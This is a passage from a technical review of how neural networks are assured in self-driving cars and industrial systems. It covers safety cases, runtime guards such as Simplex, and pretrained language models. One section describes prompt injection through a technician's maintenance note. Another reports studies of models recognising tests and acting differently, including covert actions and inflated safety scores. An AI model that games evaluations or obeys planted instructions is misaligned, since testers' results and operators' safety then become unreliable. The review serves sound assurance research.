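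Nvidia's researchers looked for this kind of connection in their steering network. In 2016, they found that its first two layers showed the outline of an unpaved road, although nobody had trained it to find roads. This showed that the network contained the information, but not that the steering depended on it. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) reports a stronger test. The researchers marked the parts of an image that seemed to matter most and shifted only those parts sideways. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much more than when they shifted only the background. The marked parts therefore influenced the steering, but the test did not establish why. A network might respond to a parked car as an obstacle or as a sign of the road's edge, and the difference would matter on a road with no parked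 cars.

Written explanations need the same scrutiny. A model may produce the sentence "slowing for the cyclist" when its braking depends on a shadow across the road. Engineers could test for this by removing the cyclist from the image and seeing whether the car still slows, or by changing the sentence inside the model and seeing whether the action changes. Guan and colleagues list the link between language and action among the field's open problems, and point out that language may improve a model's explanations without improving its driving. An explanation can make passengers feel safer even when it has no effect on how the car drives.

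### Safety cases without components

If a network has no parts that engineers can assure separately, they must divide the safety argument another way. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides it by stages of development and applies the result to Wayve's AV2.0. One author works at Wayve. The paper splits the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into three phases: setting requirements, verification and validation, and monitoring after release. These phases contain fifteen stages. For each stage, the safety case covers the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and how well the developers have measured each. A complete case has at least 150 sub-cases.

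The published extracts include evidence such as the test manager's CV, an assessment of whether the manager is suitably qualified, and a report on the quality of the training data. Such evidence can show that competent people followed a sensible process, but it is little help in predicting how the network would respond to a particular cyclist. Engineers have to learn that by testing its driving.

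Those tests also have weaknesses. The easiest method, called open-loop testing, compares the network's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. If the driver passed a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, plans that leave 0.5 metres and 2.5 metres get the same score because both are one metre from the driver's path, although the first is far more dangerous. Guan and colleagues conclude that distance from the driver's path alone provides limited evidence of safe driving. Open-loop tests also miss errors that build up. A network that drifts slightly may reach a position rarely seen in its training data, where it drives worse and drifts further.

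Closed-loop tests let the network's actions affect what it sees next, but they need a simulator. Nvidia's 2016 simulator altered recorded images to show the view from the car's new position, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. This distorted other cars, poles and trees. The 2020 report describes a case in which tuning the network to do better in simulation made it drive worse on the road.

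In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) divide the safety argument by the system's functions and the situations the car is in. They studied SimLingo, a driving system that accepts instructions in ordinary language. This creates a new hazard, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. The researchers listed five functions, including processing camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then asked what would happen if each function failed in each of nine situations, such as being at an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

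Conventional hazard analysis considers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. They then wrote two reusable argument templates, or patterns:

- **Reject Instruction** supports the claim that the system refuses dangerous instructions, with a separate sub-claim for each kind of situation.
- **Accept Adequate Instructions** supports the claim that it carries out safe and suitable ones.

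The second pattern is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. To build a safety case, engineers fill in the patterns for their system and keep dividing the claims until they can support each one with evidence. The top claim for SimLingo is that it is sufficiently safe to use in a simulator, with a camera as its sensor and other road users behaving randomly.

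The patterns specify which behaviour engineers need evidence for, regardless of how the network works inside. But whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene, and SimLingo uses the same network to interpret the scene and to drive. If the network fails to detect a person behind the car, it may accept an instruction to reverse and hit them. "Rejects dangerous instructions" and "processes camera images properly" are separate claims in the argument, but one error can make both false. Yu and colleagues present the work as a first step. They plan to add patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicting sensor data and explainability, and to study other driving models.

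### What developers say they gain

Developers of end-to-end systems argue that the boundaries assurers rely on also cause failures. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that hand-designed interfaces can fail to pass on crucial information. A detector might report a child's position and speed but not that the child is looking at a ball in the road, because nobody included a field for it. Guan and colleagues add that engineers may tune a perception module for a detection score that has little to do with good planning.

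The Tempe crash also supports this argument. The tracking data showed an object moving across the road, but a hand-written rule discarded its earlier positions at the interface between classification and path prediction. Investigators could find the fault because it arose at that interface. A jointly trained network would have had no such rule. It might have learned to use the earlier positions, or some other behavior that failed in the same situation, and engineers would have found it harder to tell which.

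The developers also doubt that hand-written rules can cope with some roads. PilotNet drove on a snow-covered road and in other conditions with unclear visual cues, such as a repeatedly patched surface. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that high performance inevitably means losing some detailed explainability. On this view, a car that crashes less often is safer even if nobody can explain its remaining crashes, and fleet statistics can eventually show whether it does crash less often, at least for the more common kinds of crash.

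Nvidia's proposal was more cautious than a purely statistical defence. Bojarski and colleagues suggested using networks like PilotNet as one component of a car with additional sensors, maps and other systems for redundancy. This design regains some independence, provided the other systems do not share the network's faults.

### What regulators require

The main requirements apply to the vehicle as a whole, so an end-to-end system can in principle meet the United Nations standard of a competent human driver. However, the manufacturer has to provide evidence of this without combining results from separate parts. Chen and colleagues consider it difficult to rely on compliance with standards alone, because there is a lack of validated standards for end-to-end AI.

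After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that the United States had no federal safety standards or assessment protocols for automated driving. At the time, companies could choose whether to submit safety self-assessments to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit them before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate them.

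NHTSA can also investigate vehicles already in use. In October 2025, it opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after reports that cars using it had run red lights and driven against the direction of traffic. The software requires a driver to supervise it, so investigators have to consider both what the software did and whether the driver had time to intervene. The equivalent of the Tempe log would be a record of whether the software had detected the red light and what it planned to do. With an end-to-end network, such a record explains the failure only if the network used the recorded detection to control the car.

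## Large pretrained models as components, from 2023

A manufacturer that wants a neural network in its product no longer has to train one itself. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many companies have built products around pretrained models, which another company has trained on broad data for general use. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next. The supplier then trains it further to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests. Developers have also adapted such models to driving, as vision-language-action models. The assurer still faces all the difficulties of deep networks, and the supplier now controls the training data and updates.

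### Abilities that no requirement asked for

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes a fictional operator that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance, using sensor readings and maintenance records. Suppose the operator chooses a language model because many of the records are technicians' notes. The model would then need to read this material and recommend no action, an inspection or a replacement.

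The model can also write computer code, translate poetry and imitate a supervisor. No requirement calls for these abilities, so the operator has to show that they do no harm. This makes innocuity the hardest of the three verification tasks. An engineer can delete unused functions from a software library, but a language model has no list of functions. Its abilities share the same weights, so nobody can remove its ability to translate poetry without risking damage to its ability to read maintenance notes. A program also calls a library function by name, whereas almost any text might trigger one of the model's abilities.

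Most of the unneeded abilities will probably never affect a generator. The ability to follow instructions is more troublesome because the product depends on it. The operator gives the model written instructions, but the model may also treat a technician's note saying "ignore vibration warnings until the new bearing arrives" as an instruction and apply it to every generator on the site. An attacker could plant such a sentence, a technique called prompt injection.

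The operator could make the software discard any output except the three permitted recommendations. A poem would then have no effect, but the model could still recommend "no action" because of the technician's note. Restricting the output turns much of the innocuity problem into a correctness problem, which is still unsolved. The restriction also works only for products that need a few fixed answers, since a product that writes repair instructions has to let free text through.

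### What the buyer cannot inspect or hold still

When a manufacturer trains its own network, some assurers treat the dataset as part of the specification. The buyer of a pretrained model usually cannot examine its training data. This also weakens the buyer's tests, because old failure reports used as test cases may have been in that data. A good score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers.

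CISA advises operators to seek contracts that detail a product's AI features and to have suppliers disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. It also advises them to request a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and would show which model it contains, but an engineer could not learn from any of these measures what the model's weights do.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while the supplier of a language model may change it without notice. An operator can avoid this by running a fixed copy on its own computers, if the supplier allows it, but must then decide when to accept improvements and how much testing to repeat.

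The inputs and outputs of these models are also much harder to describe than those of the F-15's networks, for which engineers could give each input a range. A 20-word note written with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words has 10⁶⁰ possible versions, and no simple measure of distance separates the harmless ones from the dangerous ones. Suppliers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a prompt leads to a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts on average, testers would have to repeat it about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing one.

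Even the supplier may not know everything the model can do. Lee and colleagues describe abilities that developers discover after training, sometimes only when they enlarge the model, word the prompt differently or connect it to new tools. Testing the model on its own may therefore miss what it can do inside the product. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that further training to adapt a model to one purpose can unintentionally weaken its existing protections.

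### Putting numbers on the generator

The fictional plan's targets are a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs. False alarms are supposed to be rare, but the plan gives no number, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. A safety engineer would also ask how often the system may miss a failure.

Suppose the operator has 50 generators, checks each one daily, and has two failures a year in total. That makes 18,250 checks a year. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 180 false alarms a year, or about 90 for every real failure. To have no more than one false alarm a month, the operator needs a rate of about 1 in 1,500 checks.

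Misses are harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than one failure in 20, the operator must see it predict 59 failures in a row. At two failures a year, that would take about 30 years. If the supplier replaced the model every six months, each version would be in use for about one failure. The operator could test on older records from other sites, but would need to know that those generators were similar and that the supplier had not trained on the records.

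### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in service. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model was asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from a working product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that classified it as a test.

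They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source suppliers did best in its family. OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but the 0.76 was for a model from its smaller Haiku line.

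These figures measure whether the models can recognize testing when asked, not whether they consider it unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, assuming that the models answer honestly. They also found that about 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written the transcript, so writing style can distort the comparison.

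Reading a model's answers is a poor way to check whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. In at least one layer of each model, a weighted sum of the activations separated test prompts from real ones better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The weighted sum also only weakly predicted which answers would contain such a sign.

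Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning before the models acted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed how often the models took covert actions (actions they concealed from the people they were working for). *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation made almost all the models much less biased by their own values. Other studies, reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), link models' spontaneous remarks about testing to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

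Other experiments found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues of the compliance gap, which is how much a model's rate of complying with requests differs when it infers that it is being observed. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of models with public weights, and the models' answers changed slightly at most. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so an assurer cannot assume that a new model lacks it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

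Testers of earlier systems had to reproduce the conditions that affected the task, such as rain or poor light for a pedestrian detector, but they did not have to hide that they were testing. A language model may respond to signs of a test that are unrelated to the task, such as an oddly neat question or a fictional company name.

The effect on a failure rate can be large. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, r₁ its failure rate in those tests and r₀ its rate in the others, which is also its rate in real use. Testers will measure

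a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Suppose the model recognises 80% of tests and never fails those. A real failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then be measured as 1 in 5,000. A run of 3,000 tests without a failure would normally support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. But only the 600 tests that the model did not recognise are evidence about real use, and they support a claim of fewer than 1 in 200. If the model recognised every test, no number of passes would show its failure rate in real use.

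The generator's operator can avoid part of this problem by replaying real readings and notes in their usual format, which should leave few signs of a test. Rare emergencies are harder to test this way because the operator has few recordings of them and has to stage the rest.

### Building a safety case for a general model

Safety is a property of a system in a particular setting, so it is hard to argue that a general model is safe by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the system's environment, state what the system must do, find the hazards, write safety requirements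 and confirm that these deal with every hazard. In the last three, they specify how the system works, verify it and assemble the assurance case.

Any trained network makes specification and verification difficult, but a general model also makes the first five steps difficult, because its supplier does not know where customers will use it. Only the generator's operator knows the hazards, but the operator does not know the model as well as the supplier does. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute every failure of modern aircraft to mistakes in confirming the safety requirements and none to verification, so leaving the first five steps to customers is a serious concern.

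Safety cases for large models now use several kinds of claim. Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and proposed templates that match each claim with suitable arguments and evidence. The table applies their main types of claim to the generator.

| Type of claim | Made-up example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for recommending inspections | All the evidence below |
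| Marginal | It misses no more failures than the software it replaces | Comparison on the same failures |
| Constrained | It is safe when it reads records from these 50 generators | Tests on those records and a check that blocks others |
| Limited by outside controls | It cannot send commands to a generator | Inspection of the network connections |
| Limited by the model itself | It does not follow instructions hidden in technicians' notes | Attempts to make it do so |

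Engineers can establish the claim about outside controls by conventional means, because it depends on cables and access rights. The claim about hidden instructions rests entirely on tests, so it could be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test or meets unfamiliar wording. An inability argument, that a model cannot do serious harm because it lacks the skill, has the same weakness. Tests that fail to bring out an ability are weaker evidence of safety than removal of the connection through which the model could do damage.

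To deal with updates, other researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases, which link claims to measurements that operators keep collecting. If the rate of false alarms doubled after an update, the operator would have to reconsider every claim that relied on the old rate. This works for common errors, but an increase in rarer ones, such as missed failures, might take years to appear.

Lee and colleagues also give an example of reasoning from experience, in which an updated language model is judged safe because earlier versions worked safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on safety benchmarks. They acknowledge that such reasoning cannot guarantee future behaviour. It would be much too weak for a critical function, since a new release of a car's software needs a great deal of driving if assessors have even 1% doubt that it is no worse than the previous release. Their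 case study concerns software that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it does not show whether the templates would be enough where a mistake could injure someone.

Bloomfield and Rushby examine whether suppliers could assure the general model by giving it broad rules, such as respecting privacy or avoiding harm. They consider training on such rules fairly effective, but it does not give an assurer explicit reasons to expect the model to obey them. A separate program that enforced the rules would also need to understand the situation. If someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, for example, the text does not show whether the person is improving their English or committing plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that suppliers provide programming interfaces that let each customer add protections suited to its product.

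### Arguments about high-integrity functions

Pretrained models may handle unusual situations better than networks trained for one task, which is the argument for using them in critical functions. For example, the pretrained image classifier BiT handled unfamiliar images better than ResNet-50. A language model can also read a technician's note about something that no predefined input field covers. If a product already depends on people who overlook such notes, leaving the model out may not be safer.

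Better average performance does not show that dangerous failures are rare enough. A language model may invent a plausible reading or fault, and an operator may not notice. Bloomfield and Rushby expect suppliers to improve their models considerably but doubt that the improvements will provide explicit reasons to trust the models. They accept that less demanding uses may need less assurance, and therefore a feasible number of tests. An adviser that is allowed to be wrong once in 100 cases is thus a much more realistic candidate than a shutdown system that is allowed to fail once in a billion hours.

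CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in systems that control physical processes, such as those in dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals, because the models may be unreliable and can invent information. The agencies mainly deal with cybersecurity, and their document is guidance, not a rule for certifying products. They do not oppose all AI in such plants. Conventional predictive models already run close to the machinery, while language models usually run in business systems, possibly on data exported from the plant.

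The agencies also tell operators to consider established technology first, to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need to take over.

The European Union's AI law, adopted in 2024, puts some duties on the suppliers of general-purpose models. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, suppliers whose models pose systemic risks must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties apply to the model in general, so a manufacturer that builds the model into a safety-related product must still analyse that product's hazards.

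## Guarding the network instead of assuring it

The generator's operator could inspect the cables that kept a language model from sending commands, but not the model's reasoning. Some engineers would take the same approach with any dangerous machine. They would leave the network unassured, add a simpler component to keep it from causing harm, and assure that component with the methods that already work for brakes and reactor shutdown systems. One practitioner quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) recommends that engineers "box it in and prove it" without mentioning that the component is AI.

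### The case for leaving the network unassured

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, present this as a way out of a dilemma. Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so assuring the network itself requires understanding or constraining its inner workings, and the constraints may remove the abilities that made the network attractive. But people usually want AI for reasons other than safety. In the paper's simplified example, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings. Neither function is critical if a separate collision-avoidance system, built from lidar or radar and simple rules, stops the car in time. Even lane keeping could work without AI if the car followed a cable under the road.

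A bad output from the AI then triggers the safety function instead of causing a crash. Winther and Fredriksen consider this a reliability problem, which usually requires much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem.

The argument is clearest for something like a chemical plant that already has a conventional controller and an independent shutdown system. Engineers add a learned controller and a monitor, which returns control to the conventional controller if the learned one drives the plant towards its limits. The monitor keeps shutdowns rare, and the shutdown system still keeps the plant safe. The safety case only needs to add that the new parts cannot interfere with the shutdown system. The learned controller could continue learning in service, because the argument does not depend on its weights.

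If the plant has no separate shutdown system, engineers have more to show:

- The monitor detects that the plant has left its set limits and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The conventional controller can avoid an unsafe state from the moment it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the conventional controller fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective. In its pure form, the safety argument doesn't rely on the AI at all, so, like Rushby's check on minimum competency, it must hold whatever the AI does. In the trustworthiness perspective, the argument relies on the AI because of how people have trained, analysed and tested it. A project can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much its safety case relies on the AI.

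The dependability perspective works well for an unmanned aircraft that is safe anywhere inside its permitted airspace, because a conventional navigation system can check its position and conventional guidance can turn it back. Engineers can sometimes redesign a product to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

### How Simplex transfers control

The standard pattern for these guards is Simplex, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. It has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, a simpler baseline controller and a decision module. Engineers verify the last two in advance. In a typical version, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

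1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the command could take the system before the next check.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from there, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

The third step depends on a distinction that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) draws between admissible and recoverable states. An admissible state breaks no safety limit. In a recoverable state, the baseline controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car can no longer stop in time.

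If the system starts in a recoverable state and every accepted command leaves it in one, it stays safe for any number of steps. Rushby used this inductive argument for grocery bags, and it requires no facts about the network.

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to settle under the baseline controller before switching back, because it may not be stable if it switches too early.

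### When the guard must brake

Suppose a guard checks the distance d to the nearest obstacle every T seconds. The brakes take t seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate a. If the guard waits until the next check, the car travels another vT metres first. The guard must therefore brake now if

d < vT + vt + v²/2a

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with T = 0.1 s, t = 0.3 s and a = 7 m/s², the limit is 2 + 6 + 28.6, or about 36.6 metres. If the network might accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² between checks, the limit rises to about 37.5 metres. A lidar with a range of 75 metres would give the network almost two seconds to react to a parked truck before the guard intervened.

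The calculation is simple enough to verify completely, but it depends on the value of a. On a wet road, the car might slow at only 4 m/s², and the guard would need to brake at 58 metres. If it waited until 36.6 metres, the car would hit the truck at about 45 km/h. Engineers could always assume a wet road, but on a dry road the guard would interrupt the network while it still had more than 20 metres in which to brake by itself.

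*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb that lidar range falls by a factor of ten in haze and a hundred in dense fog. The table uses the same formula to find the highest speed at which the guard could stop the car within that range.

| Conditions | Lidar range | Top speed, dry road | Top speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75 m | 107 km/h | 83 km/h |
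| Haze | 7.5 m | 28 km/h | 23 km/h |
| Dense fog | 0.75 m | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |

A guard that enforced these limits would preserve the safety argument in fog by reducing the car to walking pace.

### Detecting an obstacle without learning

The braking rule takes the distance d as given. In most self-driving cars, a learned network builds the model of the surroundings that supplies this distance. If the model is faulty, a guard that checks the car's actions against it gives no protection. Goodloe points out that a monitor can check only what engineers can specify. They can specify the boundary of a permitted area, but they cannot write a runtime check that a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird. Checking that a network has correctly recognised a pedestrian is difficult for the same reason.

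*Perception Simplex* avoids this problem by not classifying obstacles. To avoid a collision, a car needs to detect an obstacle, its distance and the part of the road it blocks. The guard can safely underestimate that distance, but engineers must strictly limit how much it can overestimate it. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. One was the Tempe crash, and the other three involved software that failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in the vehicle's path.

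Their guard uses a lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering, which contains no learned parts. The lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams and measures the distance to the first thing each one hits. Starting with the lowest beam, the algorithm calculates the angle of the line between each pair of neighbouring points. The angle is 0° on flat road and 90° on a vertical obstacle. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle has an angle α, so the angle changes by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more. The algorithm reports an obstacle when the angle changes by more than 10°, so it cannot miss a vertical obstacle that two beams hit.

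That proof holds for a person in any pose and any colour of coat, and it doesn't need a definition of a person. It assumes flat ground and exact measurements, but Bansal and colleagues extend it to sloping ground, tilted obstacles and noisy readings. The beams must still return from the obstacle, which may not happen if its surface is extremely absorbent or transparent. With the sensor in their example, an obstacle 75 metres away must also be at least 17 centimetres wide.

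More restrictively, the guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still or move away from the car. A car travelling at 20 metres per second takes about 3.2 seconds to stop, including the delay in the brakes. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.7 metres. A guard that allowed for anyone stepping into the road would have to brake for everybody within 4.7 metres of the car's path, including most people on an ordinary pavement. At 5 metres per second, the car stops in about a second, and the person covers only 1.5 metres. To drive faster without constant braking, the system must predict who is about to cross, and developers usually rely on learned networks for that.

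### Needless braking and shared information

A guard that stops the car too often will be unacceptable even if it prevents every crash. If the guard makes ten checks a second and engineers allow one false alarm in ten hours of driving, at most 1 check in 360,000 can be a false alarm. A lidar guard may also stop the car for a real obstacle that does not matter. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a cardboard box that the network recognises and plans to drive over, while the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

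In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the earlier design can perform much worse than the network alone, even when the network makes no mistakes. That design treats everything in view as if it were in the car's lane, and its only response is to bring the car to a full stop. They propose two changes.

In the first, the guard sends the network the obstacle's location and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the guard's check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the guard brakes. This adds no risk under the design's assumptions, because the guard checks every plan before the car acts on it.

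The second lets the guard use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The guard then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Safety designs normally prohibit this use of a network's output because an error could spread to the guard. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guard still protects against a missed obstacle as long as the lane estimate is correct and does not depend on the obstacle detector. The proof does not cover a guard that uses anything the obstacle detector relies on, such as a shared step that prepares the images.

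If both the lane estimate and the obstacle detector fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the chance that a wrong lane estimate causes a crash by itself, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the wrong lane estimate misleads the guard. With made-up values of 20%, 50% and 40%, the chances of a crash when both fail are:

| Design | Formula | Chance of a crash |
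|---|---|---|
| Guard that ignores the network's lanes | f₁ | 20% |
| Guard that uses the network's lanes | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 36% |
| No guard | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 60% |

How often lane and obstacle detection fail together is therefore important. Bansal and colleagues consider them independent because neither output feeds into the other, but they tested the design with TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Glare, or an error in features that both outputs use, could affect both at once. As with redundant sensors that feed one network, even a small proportion of shared failures can remove most of the benefit of separate checks.

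They report that using the lane estimate reduced needless caution in simulation. The main tests used one parked obstacle, clear daylight and no other traffic, and the researchers deliberately made the network miss the obstacle. These tests can show that the guard responds as designed, but not how often it would miss a hazard or brake needlessly on a real road. The end-to-end model could not accept instructions to replan, so they tested replanning separately with a different driving system.

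### Different sensors and smaller domains

Another answer is to accept a learned guard but make it as different as possible from the network it checks, with its own sensors, architecture and training data. A telecommunications engineer quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wanted one AI system to produce an AI component and a different one to produce its guardrails, much as companies separate developers from testers.

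Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that the failures of two such systems are independent, because some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco, for example, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise car, a situation that probably appeared in nobody's training data.

One proposal is to use a learned guard as an intermediate layer between the main network and an assured guard. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement with conventional software. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. Suppose a car's main network creates a dangerous situation once every 1,000 km, and the learned guard resolves nine out of ten such situations. The assured guard then has to brake hard only once every 10,000 km. Safety still depends on the assured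 guard, so the evidence for the learned guard only has to show that it makes hard braking tolerably rare. But the learned guard must not rely on the main network's model of the world, because neither would detect a pedestrian missing from that model.

Engineers can also limit each guard to a narrower set of conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own conventional guard. In traffic, radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras with non-learned image processing could look further ahead and slow the car earlier. This should reduce false alarms and make interventions gentler, but another component has to recognise which guard applies. That component needs assurance too, although telling a highway from a traffic jam may be easy enough to do without AI.

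### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A system could also rely less on a network when a novelty detector, such as Bishop's or the second network in SMIRK, flags an input as unlike the training data. The detector's usefulness depends on how the system responds to an alarm. SMIRK ignores a suspected pedestrian if the image is too unfamiliar, which prevents some ghost braking. But the same check could reject a real pedestrian in an unusual costume, and it cannot detect a pedestrian the first network missed.

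A car could slow down after every alarm instead, which would help with missed pedestrians. But a detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one familiar image in 10,000 would slow the car about every 17 minutes. The detector is usually itself a learned model, so engineers have to justify its error rate by testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a different kind of detector that looks for unexpected changes in a scene. The system uses its model of the world to predict its next sensor readings, and treats a large error as a "surprise". If a vehicle it has been tracking suddenly disappears, another vehicle may be hiding it. The system can add the possible second vehicle to its model and drive more cautiously. This method fails when the sensors and the model miss the same object. For example, a system that cannot detect white trucks against clouds will neither predict such a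 truck nor detect it, so there is no large error to flag.

### Deriving the guard from the rest of the system

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) start from the conventional parts of a system and calculate which network outputs would keep it safe. They apply the method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. A conventional controller uses the estimate to steer the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

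The researchers left the network out of their model of the controller and aircraft, and allowed its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. They divided positions and headings into three ranges each, then had a program search the model for every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. The assumption is that the network will produce only the remaining sequences. A monitor can check this assumption during operation by reading only the network's estimates.

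For example, suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, and a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. In the model, the aircraft is now right of the centre line and pointing further right, so only a left turn will keep it safe. The monitor rejects any estimate that would not make the controller turn left. It needs no camera because it works from the starting position and the known effect of each command. In the researchers' model of one version of the network, the estimate in this position would be acceptable about 74% of the time.

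The monitor was also small. The model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, but the monitor needed only seven. With 101 position ranges instead of three, the monitor had 301 states, and the program took 82 seconds to generate it.

This addresses the problem of perception because engineers can prove the monitored system safe without specifying what a taxiway looks like. However, the proof applies to a simplified model in which each command has a known effect, so on a slippery taxiway the aircraft could end up somewhere the model does not predict. The method also suits a taxiway better than a street, where the safe command depends on people whose movements the controller does not determine.

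The monitor can keep the aircraft safe but stop it too often to be useful. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the chance of the monitor rejecting an estimate during a run approached 100% as the run grew longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. If the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting the estimate at each step, it will stop about 63% of 1,000-step runs. Developers therefore still need an accurate network to keep the aircraft moving, though not to keep it safe.

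### When stopping is not safe

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, as a taxiing one usually can, so it needs a different fallback. Fighter aircraft with the ground-collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS use a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives as an example of a safety controller. A fixed manoeuvre suits this hazard because the ground stays where the maps show it. Other aircraft move, so avoiding them may require a more complex fallback that engineers cannot verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s, which provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

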